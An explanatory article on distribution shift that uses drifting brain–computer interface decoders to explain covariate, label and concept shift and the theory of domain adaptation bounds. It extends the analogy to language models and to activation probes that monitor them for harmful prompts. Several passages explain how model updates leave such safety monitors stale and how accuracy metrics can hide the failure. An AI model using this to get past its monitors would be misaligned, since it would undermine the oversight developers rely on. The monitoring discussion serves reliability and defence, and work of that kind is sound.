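# Covariate shift and domain adaptation: what drifting neural decoders predict for deployed AI systems

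## What is a decoder, and what does it mean for its input to drift?

A brain–computer interface records activity in a person's brain and turns it into an action, such as moving a cursor on a screen. It does this with a decoder, a learned function that estimates from the recorded signals what the person intended. Engineers fit the decoder to data from one period and use it in another. If the signals change in the meantime, the estimates get worse. Statisticians call the general problem distribution shift. Language models and the monitors attached to them are also used on inputs that differ from their training data.

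### The cursor decoder

One user of such an interface, whom researchers call T15, is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in a part of his motor cortex associated with speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he uses the implant at home with no researchers present. He moves the mouse pointer on his own computer by imagining that he is moving his right hand. Each day he runs a short calibration routine that refits the decoder.

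Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, give an early version of the cursor decoder in full. Software takes two numbers from each electrode. One counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which roughly counts the electrical pulses ("spikes") of nearby neurons. The other measures the signal's power in the frequency band where spikes appear. With 256 electrodes that makes 512 numbers, collected into a vector $f_t$ every 10 milliseconds. The output is a velocity $v_t$, which has a horizontal and a vertical part:

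$$v_t = \alpha\, v_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\, D f_t$$

All the learned weights are in $D$, a 2 × 512 table. The constant $\alpha$, usually about 0.9, blends in the previous velocity so that the cursor doesn't jitter, and $\beta$ sets the speed. A final step, left out here, makes slow movements slower and fast ones faster. Card and colleagues later replaced this linear formula with a small neural network that also converts neural features into velocity.

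Fitting $D$ requires examples of $f_t$ paired with the velocity T15 intended at that moment. Nobody can measure an intention, so the researchers use a task that lets them make a good guess at it. Eight targets stand in a ring around a ninth, one of them turns green, and T15 attempts a movement towards it. The researchers assume that he wants to go straight to the green target at a constant speed, and they leave out the moments when the cursor is already close. Linear regression then finds the weights whose outputs are closest to those assumed velocities. At first the computer moves the cursor by itself. The software refits $D$ every two or three seconds and hands control over to T15 as the predictions improve. From then on he is in a closed loop, where he sees what the decoder does and reacts, which changes the next recording.

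These labels exist only because of the green target. When T15 is reading his email, no one knows for certain where he is trying to go. Supervised recalibration, which refits the decoder with true labels, therefore takes time he could have spent using his computer. Unsupervised recalibration tries to refit the decoder without the labels.

Why refit at all? Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, list several causes of drift: arrays move, devices degrade, individual neurons change, and so does the user's behaviour. They separate two effects on the signal, using a standard description of how a motor-cortex electrode responds to direction:

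$$x = b + a\cos(\theta_p - \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the firing rate, $\theta$ is the direction the user intends, $b$ is the baseline rate, $a$ is the strength of the response, and $\theta_p$ is the electrode's preferred direction, for which the firing rate is highest.

A hypothetical electrode has a baseline of 20 spikes a second, a response strength of 10 and a preference for rightward movement. It fires at 30 when the user wants to go right, at 20 for up or down, and at 10 for left. If the baseline rises by 10, the electrode fires at 30 for up or down, but a frozen decoder still treats that rate as rightward, so the cursor pulls to the right whatever the user does. Subtracting the new average rate corrects this. If instead the baseline stays the same and the preferred direction turns from right to up, the electrode fires at 30 when the user wants to go up. The decoder then moves the cursor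 right, and no constant correction can fix the error.

### What stays fixed and what changes

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct output. Most of machine learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all examples, in training and in later use, are drawn independently from the same distribution. The cursor decoder's inputs are not independent even before they drift, because recordings 10 milliseconds apart resemble each other. After drift, they are not identically distributed either. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls the distribution of the training data the source $P$ and the distribution the model meets in use the target $Q$.

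If $Q$ may differ from $P$ in any way, unlabelled data isn't enough to correct the model. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme example in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" and vice versa, while the images stay the same, so the change can't be detected from the images. The same problem can arise with the cursor. Suppose the user moves equally often in all directions, and every electrode's preferred direction turns by the same angle. In the simple cosine model, the recordings as a whole would have exactly the same distribution as before, but the cursor would go the wrong way.

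So domain adaptation, which uses target data (usually unlabelled) to make a source-trained model work on the target, has to assume that something stays fixed. Probability theory offers two ways to split the joint distribution of inputs and outputs into factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

On the left are how common each input is and which outputs are correct for it. On the right are how common each output is and what inputs go with it. Both splits are always valid. They become useful when one factor changes and the other holds. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the main kinds of shift in this way:

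| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how common each input is | the correct output for each input | $Q(x)\,P(y\mid x)$ |
| Label shift | how common each output is | the inputs that go with each output | $Q(y)\,P(x\mid y)$ |
| Concept shift | the correct output for a given input | how common each input is | $P(x)\,Q(y\mid x)$ |

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency but the correct output for each stays the same. Suppose T15 calibrates mostly in silence and then talks while he works, so recordings that mix speech with hand imagery become common. If each of these recordings still corresponds to the same intended velocity as it did during calibration, only $P(x)$ has changed. The same happens to a chatbot when users who used to ask short questions start pasting in whole contracts, but the right answer about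 any given contract hasn't changed. Covariate shift can still do harm, because a model fitted mostly to common inputs may be wrong on those that were rare in its training data.

*Label shift* is the reverse case, in which the frequency of the outputs changes but the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. T15 calibrates on targets spread evenly around a ring and then spends an hour scrolling through a long document, so nearly all his movements are vertical. The neural activity for "up" is the same as before but occurs more often. For the chatbot, we can adapt Lipton and colleagues' example of a pneumonia outbreak. Suppose a clinic's chatbot guesses the illness behind a patient's message. In an outbreak, more of the patients have pneumonia, but those who have it describe it as patients always did.

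Label shift usually changes $P(y\mid x)$ too, through Bayes' rule. Suppose a recording is equally likely whether the user wants up or right, and that he wanted each equally often during calibration. The recording then gives even odds. If he now wants up nine times as often as right, there is a 90% chance that he wants up when the same recording appears. The brain activity that goes with "up" hasn't changed, so correcting for the new base rates is enough.

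Under *concept shift* no such correction exists, because the correct output for the same input has changed for reasons other than base rates. One example is the electrode whose preferred direction turned from right to up. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives an example for chatbots, the question of which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain, but the correct answer to the same question has since become Inter Miami.

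These categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, point out that when the classes don't overlap, a change in their proportions meets the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. They also count half a dozen alternative names for label shift, including "prior probability shift" and "target shift".

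A more consequential confusion concerns changes in the baseline. In *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of interfaces that record through the scalp, Cecotti, Shah and colleagues (2025) write that covariate shift commonly causes performance to drop from one session to the next. González and colleagues likewise classify a partly damaged sensor as covariate shift. That label fits a camera in poor light, because a dim photograph of a cat still shows a cat and seldom looks like a bright photograph of a dog. It doesn't fit the invented electrode above. When that electrode's baseline rose, a rate of 30 stopped meaning "right" and started meaning "up or down", so $P(y\mid x)$ changed, which is concept shift by the strict definition. Yet if the input is defined as the deviation from the current average, the shift disappears. The category depends on what one counts as $x$, so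 a method that relies on a fixed $P(y\mid x)$ doesn't automatically apply to a neural recording whose drift has been called covariate shift.

### Two comparisons with language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, building a reply token by token. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights. A chatbot is a language model fine-tuned to respond to users.

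In the first comparison, the language model is the decoder and the users' prompts are the recording. The model has to use the prompt to produce what the user wanted. Its input may drift in several ways. Users bring new topics and languages. Developers connect the model to tools such as web search, which add their results to the input, so the input changes even if people type exactly what they typed before. Sessions grow longer, and a request may arrive after hours of earlier work instead of at the start. All of these changes can be covariate shift. What users want from the same prompt may also change, which is concept shift. For example, "fix this bug" might once have been a request for a corrected snippet and now be a request to edit the files and run the tests. The developer may also fine-tune or replace the model, which changes the decoder rather than the recording.

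In the second comparison, the language model takes the place of the brain. As the model processes text, each of its layers computes a long vector of numbers for every token. These vectors, called activations, correspond to the neural recording. The decoder is a probe, a small classifier that estimates some property from the activations, such as whether a prompt is harmful.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, builds probes in a typical way. For each property, Duan runs up to 1,000 labelled prompts through a model, half with the property and half without where possible, and records the activation vector $a$ from a chosen layer at the last token of each prompt. Logistic regression on 70% of the prompts then finds weights $w$ and a constant $c$ such that the score $w \cdot a + c$ is high for prompts with the property and low for the rest. T15's interface has a similar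 second decoder, which detects when he wants to click using logistic regression on a vector of recorded numbers.

Developers often train such a monitor once and keep it fixed while they update the model, as *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same prompt produces different activations. The effect is similar to a change in electrodes' preferred directions. Users may be typing what they did before, but the direction $w$ may no longer separate harmful from harmless. A frozen probe that has lost accuracy for such a reason is stale, a word Wilson and colleagues also use for an old cursor decoder. Duan's updates keep the model's architecture, so the old probe can still run. A replacement model may have activation vectors of a different length, in which case the probe can't run on them.

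The prompts may drift here as well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes that detect misuse of Google's language model, considers the move from short inputs to long ones, as well as multi-turn conversations and attackers who adapt. If harmful prompts become more common but look the same as before, the probe faces label shift. If the company changes which requests it counts as harmful, the probe faces concept shift, because the same activations now need a different label.

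The usual measure of a probe is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it doesn't detect two kinds of problem. The first is an update that shifts all activations by the same vector, which moves every score by the same amount before any conversion to a probability, much as a raised baseline does in a neural decoder. The AUC doesn't change, but an alarm threshold chosen before the update is now wrong. The second is label shift. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the alarm goes off for 1% of harmless prompts. A million prompts then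 produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 true ones, even if the AUC was high on a test set that was half harmful. Duan records AUC and also the share of positive examples a probe catches at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%.

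## How much do neural recordings drift, and what does a fixed decoder lose?

Neural recordings drift on at least two timescales. An electrode's average firing rate can change within minutes, while the direction of movement it responds to tends to change over days. Both changes make a fixed decoder less accurate, but the loss from firing-rate changes is much easier to repair.

### What changes in the brain and in the device

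Perge, Homer and colleagues (2013), in *Intra-day signal instabilities affect decoding performance in an intracortical neural interface system*, measured how neural recordings from three people with paralysis changed within a session. They recorded in stretches of two to six minutes, separated by rests. Over a session, 84% of units (single neurons, or a few neighbours that the software can't tell apart) showed a statistically significant change in firing rate. A unit's largest deviation from its own mean rate averaged 49% of that mean.

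Some of this comes from the electrodes moving. An array is one rigid piece, so if it shifts in the tissue, spikes on many electrodes should change size at the same time. Perge and colleagues saw this in 9 of 23 sessions, and firing rates then changed about twice as much as usual. Spike size affected the measured rates because the software counted only spikes whose voltage fell within a set range. When one neuron's spikes shrank by 44% in an hour and a half, the software's count fell by half, although the neuron was firing slightly more often.

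Such miscounting was a minor cause. When the researchers re-sorted the clearest units' spikes by hand from the recorded voltages, the rate changes shrank by only 15%. They attribute the other 85% to physiology or unknown causes. Part of that is because the person was doing different tasks in different stretches. Between stretches with similar imagined movements, rates changed about half as much. *Classifying Intracortical Brain-Machine Interface Signal Disruptions Based on System Performance* (2020), a review, also lists attention, emotional state and arm posture as influences.

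Electrodes also lose some neurons and pick up others. *Intracortical recording stability in human brain-computer interface users* (Downey, Schwed and colleagues, 2018) tracked units in two people by spike shape. Some units changed within a day, but others stayed recognisable for weeks or even months. Over longer periods, scar tissue can wrap the electrode tips and weaken the spikes, as *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance* (2023) describes, and the implant's materials can degrade.

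Arrays usually remain usable despite this slow damage. *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 arrays for up to 7.6 years. On average, the share of electrodes that detected spikes fell from 41% in the first three months to 34% in the last three. Spikes grew weaker, possibly because the insulation was breaking down, but the background noise weakened at a similar rate. Of the 14 arrays whose decoding the researchers could assess, 11 carried usable information about intended movement throughout. So when an old decoder fails, the information it needs is usually still in the recording.

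The user's own learning can make a fixed decoder work better or worse. Cecotti and colleagues write that in scalp recordings, initially widespread activity becomes more localised with practice, so the decoder has to be refitted. But according to experiments summarised in *Tracking single units in chronic, large scale, neural recordings* (2014), subjects who use one fixed decoder day after day can develop a stable pattern of brain activity that suits it. This requires the electrodes to keep recording the same neurons.

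Neural recordings can drift even when behaviour doesn't change. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (Ma et al., 2023) reports recordings from six trained monkeys over periods of about 30 to 100 days. The recorded neurons changed substantially, while the monkeys' movements and task success were generally stable.

Cecotti and colleagues describe three levels of variation in signals recorded through the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG). Within a session, the signal changes with fatigue, attention and mood. Between sessions, the electrodes sit in slightly different places, their contact with the skin changes, and the user may have slept badly or practised. Between people, skull thickness and brain folding differ. *Discrepancy between inter- and intra-subject variability in EEG-based motor imagery brain-computer interface* (2023) found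 that EEG responses were more consistent across one person's sessions than across people. Only the first two levels affect a cursor decoder fitted to a single implant user.

### An offset and a change of tuning

The most detailed measurements of what a fixed decoder loses come from Wilson and colleagues. They analysed 73 sessions, spread over five years, with a man known as T5, who has a spinal cord injury and had two 96-electrode arrays in the hand area of his motor cortex. The cosine model from the previous section extends to all 192 electrodes at once:

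$$x = b + Ev + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the list of firing rates, $b$ the baselines, $v$ the intended velocity and $\varepsilon$ noise. The 192 × 2 matrix $E$ holds each electrode's tuning, meaning its preferred direction and response strength. A linear decoder estimates the velocity as $\hat v = D(x-b)$.

If the baselines move to $b'$, the frozen decoder's output gains the term $D(b'-b)$, a constant horizontal and vertical offset that doesn't depend on what the user intends. If the tuning changes to $E'$, the output instead gains $D(E'-E)v$, which varies with the intention $v$.

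Wilson and colleagues measured the offset as a fraction of the decoder's output when T5 was far from the target and pushing hardest. Within a session, it averaged 0.24 on held-out data. After one to two weeks, the median was about 0.79. If an offset of that size points right, the cursor moves left at only 21% of its normal speed when the user pushes left with full effort. When he pushes up, it heads 38° to the right of straight up. The researchers consider control almost impossible at this level.

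An offset can also come and go within an hour or two. One of Perge and colleagues' participants hit every target at the start of a session. About half an hour in, the cursor began drifting towards the lower left corner, and her success rate fell to zero. About 80 minutes later she was back to nearly perfect control, though nobody had changed the decoder or the task. The firing rate of one of the decoder's 26 input units had fallen by 75% and then recovered.

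In two of T5's sessions, the two kinds of drift responded differently to recentring, which replaces the old average firing rates with new ones. Accuracy is measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the intended movement that the decoder explains. Perfect decoding scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. In one session, recentring raised an old decoder's score from −0.21 to 0.23. In the other, the tuning had changed, and an old decoder scored −0.016 even after recentring. A decoder with newly fitted weights scored 0.53 on the same data.

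An offset is also easier to correct than a change in tuning. To remove an offset from the output, the software only has to estimate two numbers, and it doesn't need to know where the user was aiming. Correcting for new tuning means refitting 384 weights, which requires examples with known or inferred intentions. To correct the offset in later sessions, the researchers asked T5 to relax for 30 seconds and adjusted each decoder so that its average output over that time was zero. Offset correction also seems to do little harm when it isn't needed. *Adaptive Offset Correction for Intracortical Brain Computer Interfaces* (Homer, Perge and colleagues, 2014) found no significant change in error in the 23 cases where the unadapted decoder already performed well.

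A user who can see the cursor may partly compensate for a change in a neuron's tuning. In a simulation with eight neurons, Perge and colleagues rotated one neuron's preferred direction. The cursor's paths bent into a pinwheel, but the simulated user kept correcting and still reached the targets. Raising one neuron's firing rate from 20 to 30 spikes a second pulled the cursor slightly to one side, but raising it to 60 made the same user lose control.

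### What an angle of 71 degrees costs

Wilson and colleagues measured how far T5's tuning had changed by fitting a decoder to each session and measuring the angles between the decoders' weight vectors. The median angle was 41° within a session and 71° between sessions one to two weeks apart. Median $R^2$ fell from 0.39 to 0.21, even with the averages corrected.

This angle is in the space of weights, so it doesn't mean that the cursor goes 71° off course. For a simple case, take one axis of movement and suppose that the features are isotropic: they have zero mean and equal variance and don't correlate with each other. If $w$ holds the right weights and $w'$ the old ones, the correlation between the two decoders' outputs is

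$$\operatorname{corr}(w\cdot x,\ w'\cdot x) = \frac{w\cdot w'}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w'\rVert} = \cos\theta$$

The old decoder's output has a correlation of 0.75 with the correct decoder's at 41° and 0.33 at 71°, and the old decoder is useless at 90°. Recentring doesn't help because the features in this example already have zero mean.

T5's 41° angle is between decoders fitted to two halves of the same session, so much of it may be noise from fitting 384 weights to limited data. If all of it is noise, and other sessions are equally noisy, the cosine for the drift alone is roughly 0.33 / 0.75, or 0.43, which corresponds to an angle of about 64° rather than 71°.

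Real recordings aren't isotropic either. If they were, a decoder 71° from the right one could explain at most about 0.33², or 11%, of the variation in intended movement (slightly more allowing for fitting noise). T5's old decoders explained a median of 21%, probably because electrodes overlap in what they record. If two electrodes pick up nearly the same signal, one decoder can rely on the first and another on the second. The decoders' weights are then 90° apart, but their outputs are nearly the same. The angle between two sets of weights can therefore make the loss look worse than it is.

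### Is T5 typical, and does the drift keep going?

T5 may be less stable than most users. Hahn and colleagues correlated electrodes' tuning across days for 11 arrays in seven people, including T5. For 8 of the 11 arrays, the average correlation stayed above 0.6 for days within a month of each other. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the 71° because they compare tuning, not decoder weights, and overlap between electrodes can make the weights change even when tuning doesn't. Wilson and colleagues cite a monkey study in which fixed linear decoders performed consistently over hundreds of days, and suggest that human recordings may be less stable.

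T15, the man who uses his implant at home, has steadier signals in one respect. Card and colleagues measured how much each electrode's signal changed when he went from resting to speaking. On three of his four arrays, the cosine similarity between two days' patterns of change stayed above 0.6 even when the days were more than 18 months apart. This measure is coarse because it doesn't show whether an electrode still responds to the same sounds, and he was still calibrating his cursor decoder every day. His speech decoder gives a better hint of how much an offset can correct. In its newest version, adding one learned vector per day to the input worked better than the earlier version's nonlinear daily transformation. But the software also kept fine-tuning the rest of the network, so the offset wasn't the only part adapting.

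Wilson and colleagues simulated drift as a random walk in which each day's tuning has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the previous day's. Under that model, similarity to day 0 falls to about 0.27 after two weeks and 0.07 after four. By day 60, a simulated user with the original decoder needed 9.6 seconds to reach a target, compared with 1.5 seconds with daily supervised recalibration.

The real T5 didn't follow this course. As a baseline for testing recalibration methods, the researchers had him use a decoder from day 0 for four weeks, correcting only its offset. He needed 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 on day 28. The old decoder also partly recovered in a test where he couldn't see its output, so he hadn't merely learned to compensate for its errors. His brain activity had apparently moved back towards its earlier state. This is one recovery in one person, but a pure random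 walk across 192 electrodes would almost never return like this. T5 may have gone back to imagining the movement as he did on day 0, since Hahn and colleagues name changes in imagery as one source of variation between days. It seems worth keeping old decoders, because one may work again.

### Is this covariate shift?

The EEG literature often describes drift as covariate shift. Cecotti and colleagues define covariate shift in the standard way, with $P(y\mid x)$ fixed, but their example, the same mental task evoking different EEG patterns in different sessions or users, is a change in $P(x\mid y)$. If each task remains as common as before, Bayes' rule implies that such a change leaves $P(y\mid x)$ fixed only when each pattern becomes more or less common by the same factor for every task. Some effects of fatigue might meet this condition.

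A change of tuning alters $P(y\mid x)$, as the turned electrode in the previous section does, so much of the drift in T5's recordings is concept shift, at least in the raw signal. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (2024), which proposes a way to measure instability without labels, likewise describes the problem as a shift in the relationship between intention and recorded activity. Some EEG researchers have also stopped calling the drift covariate shift. *SPDIM* (Li, Kawanabe and Kobler, 2024) models changes across days and people that include both conditional shifts and label shift.

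The covariate-shift view has some support, though, because the brain's own link between intention and activity may be stable while the electrodes sample it differently from day to day. Ma and colleagues' results in monkeys fit this picture. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) found such stability in people over several years. (A neural subspace is a small set of combined activity patterns that captures most of what a large population of neurons is doing.) If $x$ were a position in that subspace, $P(y\mid x)$ might hardly change. But a decoder gets its input from electrodes, and working out how each day's electrodes relate to the subspace is most of the adaptation problem. Calling the drift covariate shift assumes that this relation is already known.

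### The prediction for AI

If language models drift in the same way, rotations will be harder to correct than small offsets. Suppose an update adds the same vector to all of a model's activations. The developer can then reset a probe's alarm threshold using the probe's average score on unlabelled prompts, provided that the mix of prompts hasn't changed. If the update instead turns the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, no new threshold will restore the probe's accuracy. The developer will have to find new weights for the probe, which requires labels or some substitute for them.

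## When can a model trained on one distribution be trusted on another?

T5's old decoder did badly after two weeks and better after four. The researchers could tell because they knew which targets he was aiming for. A developer without such labels might settle for an upper limit on the old model's error. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) derives the standard limit for classifiers with two possible outputs, such as a decoder that decides whether the user wants to go left or right.

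### Three terms

Let $h$ be the trained classifier, $e_P(h)$ the share of source examples it gets wrong, and $e_Q(h)$ the share of target examples it gets wrong. Let $H$, the hypothesis class, be the set of all classifiers that training could have produced, such as every possible setting of a linear decoder's weights. Then

$$e_Q(h) \le e_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The source error $e_P(h)$ is easy to measure. The second term is half the HΔH-divergence, a distance between the source inputs and the target inputs. Take two classifiers in $H$ and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The term is the largest gap that any pair produces:

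$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) = \max_{h,h' \in H} \left| \Pr_P[h \neq h'] - \Pr_Q[h \neq h'] \right|$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves on the two distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H} \left( e_P(h') + e_Q(h') \right)$$

The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves this minimum:

$$\begin{aligned} e_Q(h) &\le e_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q[h \neq h^*] \\ &\le e_Q(h^*) + \Pr_P[h \neq h^*] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H} \\ &\le e_Q(h^*) + e_P(h^*) + e_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H} \end{aligned}$$

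The first line holds because, if $h$ gets a target example wrong, either $h^*$ gets it wrong too or the two disagree. This is the triangle inequality for classification error. The second line replaces their disagreement on the target with their disagreement on the source. By the definition of the divergence, these differ by at most half the divergence. The third line holds because, when two classifiers disagree on a source example, at least one is wrong. The errors of $h^*$ on the source and the target add up to $\lambda$.

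Suppose a decoder reads one electrode and outputs "right" when the firing rate is above a cut-off. During calibration, the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 40 spikes a second, and the user wants to go right whenever the rate is above 20. Training sets the cut-off at 18, so the decoder is wrong for rates between 18 and 20, which occur 5% of the time. A week later, the rates are spread evenly between 4 and 44. Two cut-offs disagree only on the rates between them, so the second term is the largest difference in how often source and target rates fall in any one interval. Rates from 0 to 4 make up 10% of the source and none of the target, and no interval has a larger difference, so the term is 10%.

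| What happened | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" still means above 20 | 5% | 10% | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| The baseline rose by 4, so "right" now means above 24 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| All rates are now above 40, and all mean "right" | 5% | 100% | 0% | 105% | 0% |

The first two rows have identical unlabelled recordings, but the decoder makes three times as many errors in the second. In the last row the decoder makes no errors, yet the bound is above 100% and so gives no information.

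### Measuring the distance with a classifier

Estimating the divergence doesn't require labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its error rate on equal numbers of each is $r$, they estimate half the divergence as $1 - 2r$. A classifier that does no better than chance gives 0, one with a 30% error rate gives 0.4, and a perfect one gives 1.

This estimate tends to be too low, so a bound computed from it may not be a true upper limit. The bound requires the best classifier built from the disagreements between two members of $H$, and finding even the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general.

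Ben-David and colleagues tried the method on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers that labeled reviews as positive or negative based on the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs. They trained the classifiers on other product categories and tested them on clothing reviews. Classifiers trained on more distant categories made more errors, as the theory predicts. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the upper bound on the error was higher than the error rate of random guessing. The estimate was useful for ranking the sources, but not for predicting the error.

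They also extended the bound to training on a mixture of old and new labelled data. With classifiers of that size and a total distance of about 0.7, the bound is lowest when training uses no old data, however much is available, once there are about 3,130 new labelled examples.

The bound is loose partly because the divergence counts differences that don't matter to the task. A probe for harmful prompts may work as well on long prompts as on short ones. But if the old prompts were short, the new ones are long, and the activations encode length, a linear classifier can separate the two sets, which puts half the divergence close to 1. Each activation vector contains thousands of numbers, so some difference of this kind almost always exists.

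Another reason, according to Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, is that the bound has to hold for every classifier in $H$, while the developer cares about only one. They fix that classifier and train a "critic" to agree with it on source data and disagree with it on target data. If the critic can't disagree much on the target data, the classifier's error there is probably low, as long as the true labels aren't worse for the classifier than the critic's labels are.

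Across 11 image benchmarks, the most conservative version of this bound never fell below the true error but exceeded it by 28 percentage points on average. A tighter version held in 99% of cases and was off by 15 points. Four methods that estimate accuracy from the model's confidence were off by only 7 to 11 points, but they overestimated accuracy in 70–88% of cases. A developer who needs a guarantee may therefore prefer a looser bound. The tighter version held in only 75% of cases when the model had been trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart, since matched features can keep the critic from detecting the remaining error.

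### The term that needs the missing labels

Estimating $\lambda$ requires measuring how often classifiers err on the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to do this accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. They treated $\lambda$ as negligible for the product reviews, which is plausible because many words of praise and complaint are the same across products.

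Assuming that $\lambda$ is small is much less safe for neural recordings, because $\lambda$ includes the effect of concept shift. Suppose a user wants to go left and right equally often, and two electrodes both fire fast when he wants to go right and slowly when he wants to go left. If both preferences flip overnight, the recordings still consist of fast–fast and slow–slow pairs in equal numbers. The divergence is 0, and a classifier trained to tell the two days apart can do no better than chance. But the old decoder is now wrong every time, and $\lambda$ is 1.

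Newer bounds haven't removed this problem. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that source and target share one true labelling. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) tighten the critic's bound by discouraging disagreement where source and target overlap. They put $\lambda$ back into the formula and note that computing it requires target labels, but then set it to zero by making the same assumption.

### Identical recordings, opposite answers

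Now suppose only one of the two electrodes flips. A decoder that reads the other electrode works on both days, so $\lambda$ is 0. The new recordings consist of fast–slow and slow–fast pairs, which never occurred during calibration, so the change is detectable. But the recordings don't show which electrode flipped, so "right" could be slow–fast, if it was the first, or fast–slow, if it was the second.

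Both possibilities produce exactly the same unlabelled data but require opposite answers for every recording. A decoder that is always right under one is therefore always wrong under the other, and one that guesses at random is wrong half the time under both. No algorithm can be wrong less than half the time under both, however much unlabelled data it has.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this is a general problem. For every learner that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data, however much of each, they construct a case with covariate shift and a tiny $\lambda$ in which, with probability at least one half, the learner gets at least half of the target wrong. The two electrodes fit this pattern. Their change counts as covariate shift because the definition only requires that an input occurring on both days have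 the same correct output, and here no input occurs on both days.

A second theorem covers the case where the divergence is tiny but $\lambda$ may be large. For example, the calibration data might contain only odd spike counts, all meaning "left", and later recordings only even ones. With cut-off decoders and 1,000 equally common counts of each kind, half the divergence is 0.001, because any interval contains nearly equal shares of both. The old decoder is perfect if the even counts also mean "left" and always wrong if they all mean "right", but the unlabelled data are again the same in both cases.

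So covariate shift can't make up for a large divergence or a large $\lambda$. When both are small, the bound already guarantees a low target error for a classifier with a low source error, and assuming covariate shift adds nothing. Researchers disagree over what to call neural drift, but even if they established that a set of recordings showed pure covariate shift, this alone wouldn't make an old decoder safe to use.

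The odd and even counts are artificial, but real recordings have a similar problem because a list of 192 firing rates almost never repeats exactly. If no input occurs twice, any set of labels is compatible with covariate shift. The assumption is useful only when combined with a rule that relates different inputs, such as that similar recordings have similar meanings.

### Assumptions that rule out the bad case

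The usual way to strengthen covariate shift is to require overlapping support. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it, and the requirement is that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The amount of overlap matters too. Suppose that no input is more than $w$ times as common in the target as in the source. Under covariate shift, each input then contributes at most $w$ times as much to the target error as to the source error, so

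$$e_Q(h) \le w\, e_P(h)$$

The importance weight of an input is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the source distribution, and $w$ is the largest such weight. If the source error is 1% and $w$ is 10, the target error is at most 10%. For the fast–slow recordings $w$ is infinite, because the calibration data contained none. If one calibration recording in a million had been fast–slow and another one in a million slow–fast, the supports would overlap, but $w$ would be half a million and the guarantee would be useless. Developers can also use importance weights to reweight the training data.

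Even good overlap doesn't make adaptation easy when there are very many possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which are usually easier to get than labelled data.

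Label shift is easier, because the inputs that go with each output can't change. Suppose a click decoder reports a click for 90% of the moments when the user wants one and 10% of the moments when he doesn't. Under label shift those two rates stay the same. If the decoder reports a click 26% of the time in a new session, the share $q$ of moments when the user wants to click must satisfy

$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.26$$

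so $q$ is 20%. Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift relies on this relation. No labels from the new session are necessary, but the decoder must respond differently to the two classes. The assumption is also partly testable: under label shift, a fast–slow recording could never have appeared, so its appearance refutes the assumption.

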